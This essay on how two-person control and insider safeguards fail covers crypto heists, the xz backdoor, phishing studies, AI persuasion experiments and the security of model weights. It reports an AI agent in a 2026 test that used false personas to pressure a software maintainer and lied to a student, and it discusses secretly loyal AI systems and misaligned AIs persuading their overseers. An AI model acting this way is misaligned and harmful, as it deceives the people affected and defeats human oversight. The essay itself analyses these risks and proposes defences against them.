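Walters, Cho and the guards at Yoon's residence could all refuse because a leader needed them to act. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this need. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems and robots did those jobs and obeyed one person, that person would no longer have to persuade anyone to cooperate.

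The argument is partly about independence. Suppose a plan needs 20 officers, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, so the chance that nobody refuses is 12 percent. If 20 copies of one AI system replace them, and that system has a 10 percent chance of refusing such an order, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that none refuses is close to 90 percent.

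Davidson and colleagues also warn that someone who controls an AI company might build systems that appear to serve the public but secretly serve him, and that those systems could pass this loyalty on to the successors they help build. They also warn that a few people might get sole use of the most capable systems for planning, hacking, weapons design or persuasion. They note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. This is consistent with Singh and suggests that a usurper would not have to automate the whole army.

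The night Nixon had special prosecutor Archibald Cox dismissed is an awkward example of how reluctant officials restrain a leader, because Solicitor General Robert Bork carried out the order that same evening, after his two superiors had refused. Officials who refuse an order are more likely to delay a determined leader and alert others than to stop him. Replacing them with obedient machines would remove both the delay and the warning.

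There are serious objections to the scenario Davidson and colleagues described in April 2025. It requires AI far more capable than anything available then, and the danger from obedient or secretly disloyal systems also depends on armies and governments deploying them in critical posts. An automated force would still need fuel, spare parts, electricity and data centers, and for some time the people supplying them could go on strike. Rival states, companies and branches of government would have AI of their own. Davidson and colleagues also make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup, so they describe how one could happen but not how likely it is.

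The best objection is that AI could be a stronger check than people. A system trained to follow the law would not fear for its pension or wait to see which side was winning, and every copy would refuse an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues agree that designers will face pressure to build such systems, especially for military use, but they worry about cases where the law is unclear or the leader controls what the system is told. Yoon's declaration of martial law in Seoul on 3 December 2024 was such a case. Presidents have the power to declare martial law, Yoon claimed there was an emergency, and no court had ruled. A machine guarding the Assembly would have needed a rule that the Assembly's constitutional right to vote, even under martial law, outweighs an order from the commander-in-chief. Designers could write this rule in advance, but a president could press them to leave it out.

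Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, have independent groups test it for hidden loyalties, and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Using several suppliers would restore some of the independence that identical copies lack. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections. Where a supplier's own software enforces the limits, however, he would need help from the engineers who build and maintain the systems. They could refuse, as Richardson did, unless AI had replaced them too.

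## One deception aimed at several people, 2022 to 2026

The engineers who maintain a security system can also undermine it by accident if somebody takes over one of their computers. In February 2025 hackers took over the computer of a developer at Safe, a company whose software lets several people control cryptocurrency jointly. They then used Safe's website to deceive three people at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, and stole about $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor.

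### Three signatures and one web page

Multi-signature approval works like a vault that takes several keys to open. A "wallet" program on a blockchain, a public ledger, releases cryptocurrency only when enough authorized people have signed the same transaction. Each person signs with a secret key, often stored on a small device called a hardware wallet. The device computes the signature from the key and the exact transaction, so the signature is invalid for any other transaction.

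Bybit required at least three signatures to move money out of its "cold wallet", where it stored reserves away from the internet. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain how such a transfer normally works:

1. One signer proposes the transfer on Safe's website and signs it.
2. Safe's server shows the proposal to the other signers on the same website.
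3. They sign it on their own devices.
4. Once there are three valid signatures, anyone can submit the transaction, and the wallet carries it out.

The attack began on 4 February, when the Safe developer downloaded what looked like a stock-market simulator, probably because someone had tricked them. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), this developer was one of very few people with high-level access. The hackers got past the extra login check by taking over sessions in which the developer had already logged in, and they timed their activity to fit the developer's working day. On 19 February they added their own code to Safe's website. The code did nothing unless a transaction involved Bybit's wallet or one other address, so other customers had no problems to report.

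Two days later, Bybit's staff began a routine transfer from the cold wallet. When a signer clicked to approve it, the hidden code swapped in a different transaction, sent it to the signer's device, and then restored the original details. Rivas and colleagues infer from the code that the web page showed every signer the transfer they intended to make. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to the blockchain security firm CertiK, he said that all the signers had seen the same false display.

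The transaction they signed made the wallet run a command in a program the hackers had written. The command was called "transfer", but it moved no money. It replaced the program that governed the wallet with one the hackers controlled. The hackers could then empty the wallet, which held more than 400,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether, without any further signatures.

The evidence for the false web page is strong. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that Sygnia, a security firm Bybit hired, found the altered code in files saved by all three signers' browsers. A public web archive had also captured the site twice on 19 February, before and after the change. The hackers removed the code two minutes after the theft.

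Sygnia found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems. That finding favored Bybit, its client, but Safe confirmed that the attack had come through Safe's systems, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*.

### More signers or a separate check

Nothing suggests that any of the three signers was dishonest or that they colluded. The same false web page deceived all three. The gang that robbed the Northern Bank in Belfast had to take a second family hostage to get a second key, but an extra signer at Bybit would have made almost no extra work for the hackers, because that person would have looked at the same page.

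Suppose that attackers control the page and that each signer independently has a 95 percent chance of approving a transfer that looks routine. With *n* signers, the chance that all of them approve is

0.95ⁿ

The chance that the fraud succeeds is then 86 percent with three signers and 74 percent with six. If Bybit had kept three signers and added one separate check that exposed such a fraud nine times in ten, the chance would have fallen to 8.6 percent. Achieving the same reduction by adding signers would take about 45 more. These percentages are only illustrative, but any similar figures would favor the separate check.

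Bybit already had a separate check of a kind, because a hardware wallet receives the real transaction whatever the web page shows. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM said the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. Zhou acknowledged that he had not checked his own device properly.

Rivas and colleagues also criticize the signers for trusting the website, but show why a more careful person might have missed the fraud. The most important warning was a field labeled "operation", which contained a 1 where an ordinary transfer has a 0. The rest was a long string of digits and letters. Some devices can't show even this much, so their owners have to sign blind. A signer who noticed the 1 could have remembered that a legitimate Bybit transaction on 14 January also had one. Nuclear rules would require both partners to be able to detect a wrong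 step, but few people know enough to do that on such a screen.

Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet program that allowed only ordinary transfers, which a device can show in readable terms. They also suggest that it could have run its own service to check each transaction against company rules. That service would have had to raise the alarm before the third person signed, because the wallet accepted any transaction with enough valid signatures, no matter who submitted it.

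Software could also have detected that the signatures did not match the transfer on the web page. Safe has since added a check for this to its server, but someone who takes over the server might turn it off, so Bybit would be safer running its own check on a separate computer.

The industry had received a warning four months earlier, in October 2024, when hackers stole about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending platform. They showed several signers harmless transactions while the signers' devices signed harmful ones. The hackers had posed as a known contact and sent a developer a file containing malware. Radiant said the developer shared the file with colleagues for comment, which spread the infection. Like the laboratory technician with the forged order, the developer vouched for the file in good faith.

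### Drift and Binance

In the Drift theft of April 2026, the attackers dealt with the staff in person. Drift is a cryptocurrency trading platform, and any two of the five members of its "Security Council" could approve a change of control. Mondaq's *Drift Protocol Exploit* describes how people posing as a trading firm began meeting Drift's staff in autumn 2025. They went to conferences, joined working sessions, helped fix small problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Two council members eventually signed transactions without realizing that these transferred control of the platform. The thieves took about $285 million within minutes.

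Letting any two of five people approve makes it easier to keep working when someone is ill, but it gives an attacker ten possible pairs. If each person has an independent 5 percent chance of signing something harmful, the chance that at least two sign is 2.3 percent, compared with 0.25 percent if two specific people had to approve.

Drift's signatures also did not expire. Transactions on its blockchain normally lapse after about 90 seconds, but the attackers used a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. BlockSec (2026), a security firm, points out that this removed the protection of a short expiry. The attackers could collect one signature, wait for the other and choose when to use them. A compulsory delay between approval and execution would have given the other three members time to object.

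Binance, a much larger exchange, lost $6.3 billion in October 2026. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarizes the company's account. In September someone offered one of its engineers a job, and at the second interview told the engineer to download a test assignment containing malware. The hackers used the engineer's computer to take over two more, then used stolen credentials to reach the system that signs transactions. They didn't have to deceive the owners of the other two computers separately. American agencies blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

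Binance said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts during 2026. That count can't give a success rate, because it leaves out any attempts the company missed, and several attempts may have belonged to one campaign. The company noticed the first large transfers, worth almost $400 million, while the theft was still under way. It then lost time working out how to revoke access and authorizations. The early warning would have been much more useful if Binance had prepared a way to act on it.

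### Invented colleagues

In January 2024 the engineering firm Arup told Hong Kong police that fraudsters had deceived an employee by faking several of his colleagues on a video conference. A message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer had invited him to the call to discuss confidential payments. According to the police account in Construction Management, the fraudsters used recordings of past video conferences to imitate the faces and voices of Arup staff. The employee sent HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reported that police called it the first scam of its kind in the city.

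Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. A meeting would help overcome such doubts because several colleagues treating a request as normal look like independent confirmation, whereas a single message from a senior manager asking for secrecy is a familiar kind of fraud. In this case, the same fraudsters were behind all the apparent colleagues. A second employee with the power to block the payments could have joined the same call and believed it too.

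The employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain. About a week passed between the first contact and when the company began to investigate. Checking with head office before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss, provided he used a telephone number he already had rather than one from the message.

Lasse Collin, who maintained a free program called xz Utils, had no head office to ask. Many versions of the Linux operating system use xz to compress files, but Collin looked after it largely alone and without pay. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in late 2021. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, records what happened next:

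- On 22 April 2022 "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Collin had not accepted one of Tan's changes, although he had already accepted four.
- On 19 May "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained a related version of the program. Collin apologized the same day, and wrote that his resources were too limited and Tan might take a bigger role.
- On 27 May Kumar complained again about the delay.

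Securelist treats all three names as fictitious identities used together to make Collin hand over the project. That is the most likely explanation, though nobody has publicly identified the people behind the names. The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan later became co-maintainer, with the power to add code without anyone's approval.

Adding Tan as a second maintainer made the project less secure, because either maintainer could release the software alone. In February and March 2024 Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let its makers into other people's servers. Part of the harmful code was only in the packaged release, not in the public source files that other programmers were likely to read. More reviewers would not have found that part if they all read only the public files. Rebuilding the package from those files and comparing it with the released one would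 have been a separate check.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because remote logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first harmful release and before most widely used versions of Linux had adopted it. Freund did not help maintain xz, and neither Tan nor Tan's apparent supporters had tried to influence him. But he might not have noticed a slightly more efficient backdoor.

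### How many people click and how many report

Unlike these cases, phishing exercises can show how often people fall for a deception, because the organizers know who received each message. In phishing, an attacker poses as a trustworthy sender to get people to open a harmful link or give away a password.

Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun of ETH Zurich ran one of the largest phishing studies, *Phishing in Organizations* (2022). Over 15 months they sent simulated phishing emails to 14,733 employees of a large company. About 32 percent clicked on a link or attachment in at least one email, and about 25 percent did something dangerous, such as entering a password.

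Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues tested more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system with ten phishing messages in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a request to update an email password, but almost 31 percent clicked on a notice about a new vacation policy. Over eight months, more than half of the staff clicked at least once. Training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Lain and colleagues found that a common kind of training, which appears as soon as someone clicks, could make employees more likely to fall for later messages.

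Differences in message quality weaken two-person control when both people receive the same message, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to send a poor message that fools 2 percent of people and a good one that fools 31 percent. The average person then has a 16.5 percent chance of being fooled. If two people's chances were independent, both would be fooled 2.7 percent of the time. Because they receive the same message, the figure is instead the average of 0.02² and 0.31², or 4.8 percent.

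Reporting is less common than deleting or ignoring a message, but it can be quick. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. The researchers estimated that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and one report would probably arrive within five minutes. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* gave a similar rate for simulated exercises, in which about 20 percent of users reported the message. Of those who clicked, 11 percent also reported it.

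Even a report after five minutes comes too late to save the first victims. Verizon found that people who clicked a phishing link typically did so 21 seconds after opening the email and entered their details 28 seconds later. A report can still protect everyone who hasn't opened the message yet, if security staff can delete it from all inboxes.

A security planner would want to know what share of the people who refuse a request also report it. These figures don't measure that, because some recipients who didn't report never saw the email or never realized it was suspicious. The Amsterdam experiment on unethical requests comes closer, since every student who didn't comply had considered the request. About two in five of those students reported the experimenter, but there were only about 35 of them.

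Phishing rates also can't easily be applied to bribery or patient persuasion. An employee can report an email with one click, without accusing a colleague or admitting to contact with a criminal. Someone who has spent months getting to know a recruiter has more to explain when reporting it. On the other hand, an employee who opens a link about vacation policy hasn't agreed to hurt anyone, and most who click would presumably refuse to help a thief.

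### Saboteurs hired through messaging apps

There is no equivalent of the phishing exercise for large-scale bribery. The nearest real example is Russia's recruitment of saboteurs through messaging apps, chiefly Telegram. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian diplomats, many of them suspected spies. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said in October 2024 that Russia had turned to proxies, including criminals, for some of the work its officers used to do.

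Most of these recruits have no special access, so they are not insiders. Recruiters often start with small tasks, such as photographing a building or spraying graffiti, and offer more money for arson. In Britain, Dylan Earl contacted the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, through Telegram and helped arrange a fire in March 2024 at a London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine. Others recruited the men who set the fire. A court sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison in 2025, and a jury convicted an associate of failing to disclose what he knew about planned attacks.

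Officials have published several totals, which cover different periods and offenses:

| Stage | Official figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approached | No reliable total | Everyone who saw an offer and ignored it |
| Recruited | Ukraine: more than 800 over about two years, as of late 2025 | Recruits the authorities never identified |
| Arrested | Ukraine: more than 700 from spring 2024 to mid-2025; Poland: 55 by October 2025 | People who escaped or whom police have not linked to Russia |
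| Reported the offer | No reliable total | Everyone who refused and told nobody |

Ukraine's figures come from its security service, the SBU, which is fighting the recruiters and has reason to publicize its successes. The SBU said about a quarter of the people it had arrested were under 18. The totals also combine recruits who wanted money, others who sympathized with Russia, and a few who did not know what they were carrying.

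Nobody can calculate how often such offers work without knowing how many people were approached. The 800 people who agreed would be one in ten if recruiters reached 8,000 people, but one in 1,000 if 800,000 saw the advertisements. A post in a large Telegram channel costs almost the same whether 100 people read it or 100,000, so a very low acceptance rate may be good enough for the recruiter.

To make reporting easier, Ukraine's SBU set up a Telegram chatbot where people can send details of anyone who tries to recruit them. Police have also warned pupils in schools. The number of messages would show whether more people were coming forward, but one recruiter may contact hundreds of people, and several of them may report the same account. To estimate the reporting rate, officials would also need to know how many people refused a recruiter without reporting it.

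## AI systems as persuaders, 2024 to 2026

Recruiters on Telegram can advertise cheaply, but someone still has to talk to the people who answer. A chatbot can hold all those conversations at once. Since late 2024, researchers have measured how much conversations with chatbots change people's opinions and, more recently, whether they get people to give money. No published experiment has tested how often a chatbot could get a guard or a launch officer to break a rule.

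### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging messages for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it. In the average condition, their final agreement was 9.4 points higher than the control group's.

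Giving the models personal information, such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for an opinion, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average, although many people had worried that AI would persuade by tailoring arguments to each person. Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped more, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible.

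The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and had it choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Sole control of persuasive AI, which Davidson and colleagues feared, therefore looks harder to achieve. The big developers may still keep an edge, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size but trained differently, were 3.5 points apart.

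The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. Nearly 30 percent of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. Inventing facts does not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a model instructed to do so was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. More likely, a model that makes as many claims as it can gets more of them wrong.

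A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from four companies with skilled human persuaders. The four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

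Three of the experiments covered British policy questions. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

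| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from their round alone, while the other figures pool several rounds. Coaching let the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance.

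The AI won largely by writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. How much participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false. This is a problem for two-person control where the second person judges a written case for an action, though it matters less where they inspect a wire or a seal.

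In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for that charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over a control group, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. Some of the AI's advantage over the canvassers came from larger gifts, and the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher. This matters for security because a guard who is a little more willing to open a vault may still not open it.

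Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, in an unplanned follow-up. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the donors received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

An attacker doesn't need a lasting persuasive effect to get one file sent the same afternoon, but does need one to prepare an insider over several months, unless regular conversations keep renewing the effect. Nobody yet knows whether such conversations would renew it, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

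### From an opinion to a broken duty

The participants had almost nothing to lose, as in the experiments on bribery and cheating, and no donor gave up more than £1. They were also paid volunteers who had agreed to chat with strangers, whereas security staff have training and colleagues to consult.

The measured shifts in opinion aren't probabilities. An average of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that a quarter of people moved 52 and the rest didn't move. In neither case would a security planner know how many people would act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior were uncorrelated. Conversations full of facts, which change opinions most, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

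People with strong commitments seem harder for chatbots to persuade. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in national elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. American voters had heard about both candidates for years. Someone who has followed a safety rule for years is probably more like those voters than like a person with no firm view on housing policy.

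Leib, Köbis and colleagues came closer to testing rule-breaking in a study published in 2024. More than 1,500 participants read a piece of advice and then reported a private die roll for money, as in the experiments on cheating in pairs. Advice that encouraged lying made them lie more. Text from an early language model worked as well as text written by people, even when participants knew its source. Advice to be honest had no effect. The experiment shows that people will accept an excuse to lie from a machine, at least when lying carries no penalty.

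An older and much less rigorous test involved volunteers who had resolved in advance to refuse. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk them into releasing it, with money at stake. By his own account he succeeded three times out of five. His results are weak evidence about guards, because he kept the conversations secret and the volunteers knew that giving in would hurt nobody. They do suggest that people who firmly intend to refuse may still be persuaded.

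### Attachment to chatbots

Human recruiters often become an insider's friend or lover before they ask for anything. Chatbots can also become companions, and some people grow dependent on them. In an experiment published in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it, although this may be because lonely people used it more.

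Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. The apps replied manipulatively to more than a third of 1,200 farewells, for example by appealing to guilt. In the team's experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many further messages, mostly out of curiosity or anger. The tactics changed a decision people had just made, but staying in a chat for another minute is a very small concession.

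Attachment to a chatbot has accompanied much more serious acts. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot, which encouraged him when he told it he was an assassin, whereas a friend might have called the police. A court sentenced him to nine years in 2023. The chatbot probably did not give him the idea, since he had already applied for jobs that would have brought him near the royal family, and he was psychotic at the time.

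The closest case to a compromised insider is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that LaMDA, an unreleased company chatbot he was testing, was sentient and had interests that deserved protection. He told his managers, who rejected the claim. He then found the chatbot a lawyer, gave documents to a U.S. senator's office and, in June 2022, published his conversations with LaMDA. Google dismissed him for violating its confidentiality and data security policies.

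Lemoine broke a duty to his employer for the sake of a chatbot, and he did it openly because he thought it was right. Nothing suggests that LaMDA was pursuing a plan. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to the system and that it knew of no one else who had made claims like his. That implies a rate of one in several hundred, but the figure is very rough, comes from an interested party, and describes a primitive chatbot that nobody had designed to recruit anyone. This is still one of the few cases in which even rough numbers are known for both the insiders exposed and those who acted.

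### An AI agent and a software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser, put pressure on a real person during a government test of how well agents could attack a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that it deliberately runs such tests under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off.

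The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that a programmer outside the test was connected to its target. According to SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests*, it then used false identities to press him to accept a harmful change to free software he maintained, but he refused.

A student in Texas, Sinan Can Demir, had noticed the harmful change and warned the maintainer in public. Two accounts, both run by the agent, then insisted Demir was wrong. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that their agreement made him start to doubt himself. He ran the code on an isolated system, checked it with Claude's help, and found he had been right. In a Reuters interview carried by NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, he said he had thought his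 opponent was human because it was so clearly lying.

Invented supporters had also helped to wear down the maintainer of xz, over weeks rather than days. Demir escaped because he checked the behavior of the code itself, which the agent could not influence. His use of Claude is more awkward, because Claude Mythos 5 was behind the deception. The copy he consulted had no part in the agent's task and evidently answered him honestly. If both copies had shared a hidden loyalty, Claude would have been a poor source for a second opinion.

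AISI asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", because its own choices in setting up the test had partly enabled the behavior. A single refusal also can't show how often such attempts would succeed. The incident does show that a model can start manipulating a person who stands in the way of its goal without being instructed to.

### Whether useful advice is more dangerous than argument

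People who fear extreme persuasion by AI don't necessarily expect it to work through argument. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay, rejects the image of a persuasive salesman and instead describes a politician whose AI adviser has been right many times, including once when ignoring it cost the state $40 million. The AI now tells him that a longtime aide is undermining him. A think-tank report and many letters from voters seem to confirm this, but they all trace back to the same AI.

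This politician has good reason to believe what he reads. If he checked every piece of advice, he would lose most of its benefit, and rivals who trusted their AI would move faster. The AI can mislead him without lying much, by presenting the evidence on one side and leaving out the rest. Unlike a human adviser, an AI system could do this at the same time to the politician, his staff, his party and the official who is supposed to check him. The essay predicts that AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, but does not claim that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

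Evidence from medicine suggests that trained professionals accept wrong suggestions from a machine they trust. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Two radiologists reading the same scan with the same wrong suggestion would therefore often have made the same mistake.

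Skeptics doubt that conversation can make most people act against strong commitments. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are good at rejecting messages that clash with their beliefs or interests, and that propaganda works mainly on those who already lean its way. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American general elections and estimated that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. If professional campaigners can't get someone to switch parties, which carries no risk, a chatbot seems unlikely to get an officer to commit treason. People can also easily stop talking to a chatbot, and by itself it can't back its words with money or threats.

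The skeptics are probably right about treason, but their argument doesn't apply to the politician or the radiologists, none of whom knowingly acted against a commitment. An officer who approves a transfer because a reliable assistant has summarized it as routine believes she is doing her duty. She has been deceived, as the laboratory technician was by the forged order, and for the same reasons. Mercier's account is consistent with this, since he expects people to trust sources that have proved competent and seem to share their interests.

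The skeptics' case would be weaker if people who had promised to follow a rule, and had something serious to lose, broke it much more often after talking to an AI than after talking to a person. The other side's fears would look exaggerated if professionals who had relied on an assistant for months still caught its errors when a decision was important. An employer could test this much as companies test staff with phishing emails, by planting a few harmful recommendations among an assistant's good ones and counting how many people notice when working alone and how many pairs notice when working together.

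The defenses proposed in the essay are mostly meant to restore independence. One is to use AI systems with conflicting goals to expose one another's lies. Another is to avoid giving copies of one system a large shared memory across a government, because that memory would help them coordinate. The essay does not express confidence in either defense. Rival systems might collude, and a politician who sees two trusted advisers contradict each other may pick the one he prefers.

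### Two approvals for model weights

At an AI developer, the most sensitive thing an insider can take is usually a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its restrictions. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it announced that two people would have to authorize access to the weights of its most capable models. OpenAI had described a similar rule a year earlier, requiring more than one person to approve access to the storage holding its sensitive research weights.

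Both are the companies' own statements. No publicly known independent test shows how often a second approver looks closely at a request or rejects one. About a week before its announcement, Anthropic had also narrowed the standard it set itself to exclude sophisticated insiders, which it defined as people who had, or could request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic was open about this exclusion, but it covers many of the people a persuader would most want to reach.

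The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules to protect AI developers against the most capable governments, which might spend up to $1 billion on a single operation. Two authorized people must approve critical operations on protected models, and software or divided cryptographic keys must enforce this. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must hold the highest of five clearance levels. Two authorized people must also be present at all times in the rooms where staff can reach the protected network.

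The draft's acknowledgments list security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI among the contributors, but that doesn't show that either company follows the draft. The task force behind it hopes only to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

To make collusion harder, the draft reproduces advice from the U.S. government's standard catalog of security controls that organizations consider rotating the duty of authorizing. Suppose that ten people share this duty, that a manager draws two of them at random each day, and that two of the ten have agreed to steal the weights. There are 45 possible pairs, so the conspirators will be on duty together about once in 45 days. The chance that this happens at least once in the first 45 days is

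1 − (44/45)⁴⁵ ≈ 64 percent

Rotation therefore delays two patient conspirators more than it stops them, though the delay gives others time to notice. Rotation doesn't help if all ten consult the same AI assistant about each request, since any pair will have read the same advice. As with the nurses' double-checks, the second person should see the original request before any summary, including one written by a machine.

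Another control in the draft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the protected computers, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment at the moment of theft. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the limit were 10 megabits per second (both figures are illustrative), copying them out would take more than 18 days, however many people the thief had persuaded. Anyone able to replace the equipment would still need to be monitored.

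### Manipulation in safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks in which they list the dangerous abilities they test for and promise safeguards if a model reaches a certain threshold. They have treated persuasion inconsistently. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in its first framework, published in December 2023. It dropped persuasion from the April 2025 revision, relying instead on usage rules for customers, such as a ban on political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse.

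In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models in its 2025 policy but said the risk was not yet understood well enough to justify a commitment. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess.

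These documents show what the companies have promised, and outsiders can check some of the underlying facts. AISI's researchers have measured how persuasive models from all three companies are, but the public has to trust that the companies follow their two-party rules. Those experiments and Google's threshold both concern a model's effect on the public. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that works against its developer as a kind of insider threat, but they leave measures specific to it for a later version of their draft. A company could follow the current draft and meet Google's threshold without testing whether its model could persuade two engineers to approve a transfer.

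## The odds when many insiders are approached at once

Nobody has measured how often a persuader could get two people to approve a theft, but a simple model shows which quantities matter most. The probabilities below are illustrative, including the 5 percent chance that any one person gives in.

### The same deception for both approvers

Suppose an attacker tries one deception on both approvers, as the hackers did with Bybit's signers. With probability *c* it works on both. Otherwise each approver fails independently with probability *q*. The chance that both approve is

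*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*²

To isolate the effect of *c*, hold each person's total risk, *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*, at 5 percent. If *c* is zero, *q* is 5 percent and the formula gives the familiar 0.25 percent. If *c* is 2 percent, *q* drops to 3.06 percent, and the chance that both approve is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 2.1 percent

The attacker's chance of fooling both people is eight times as high, even though neither has become easier to fool. A third approver who sees the same deception would lower the attacker's chance only to 2.0 percent, because nearly all the remaining risk is *c*.

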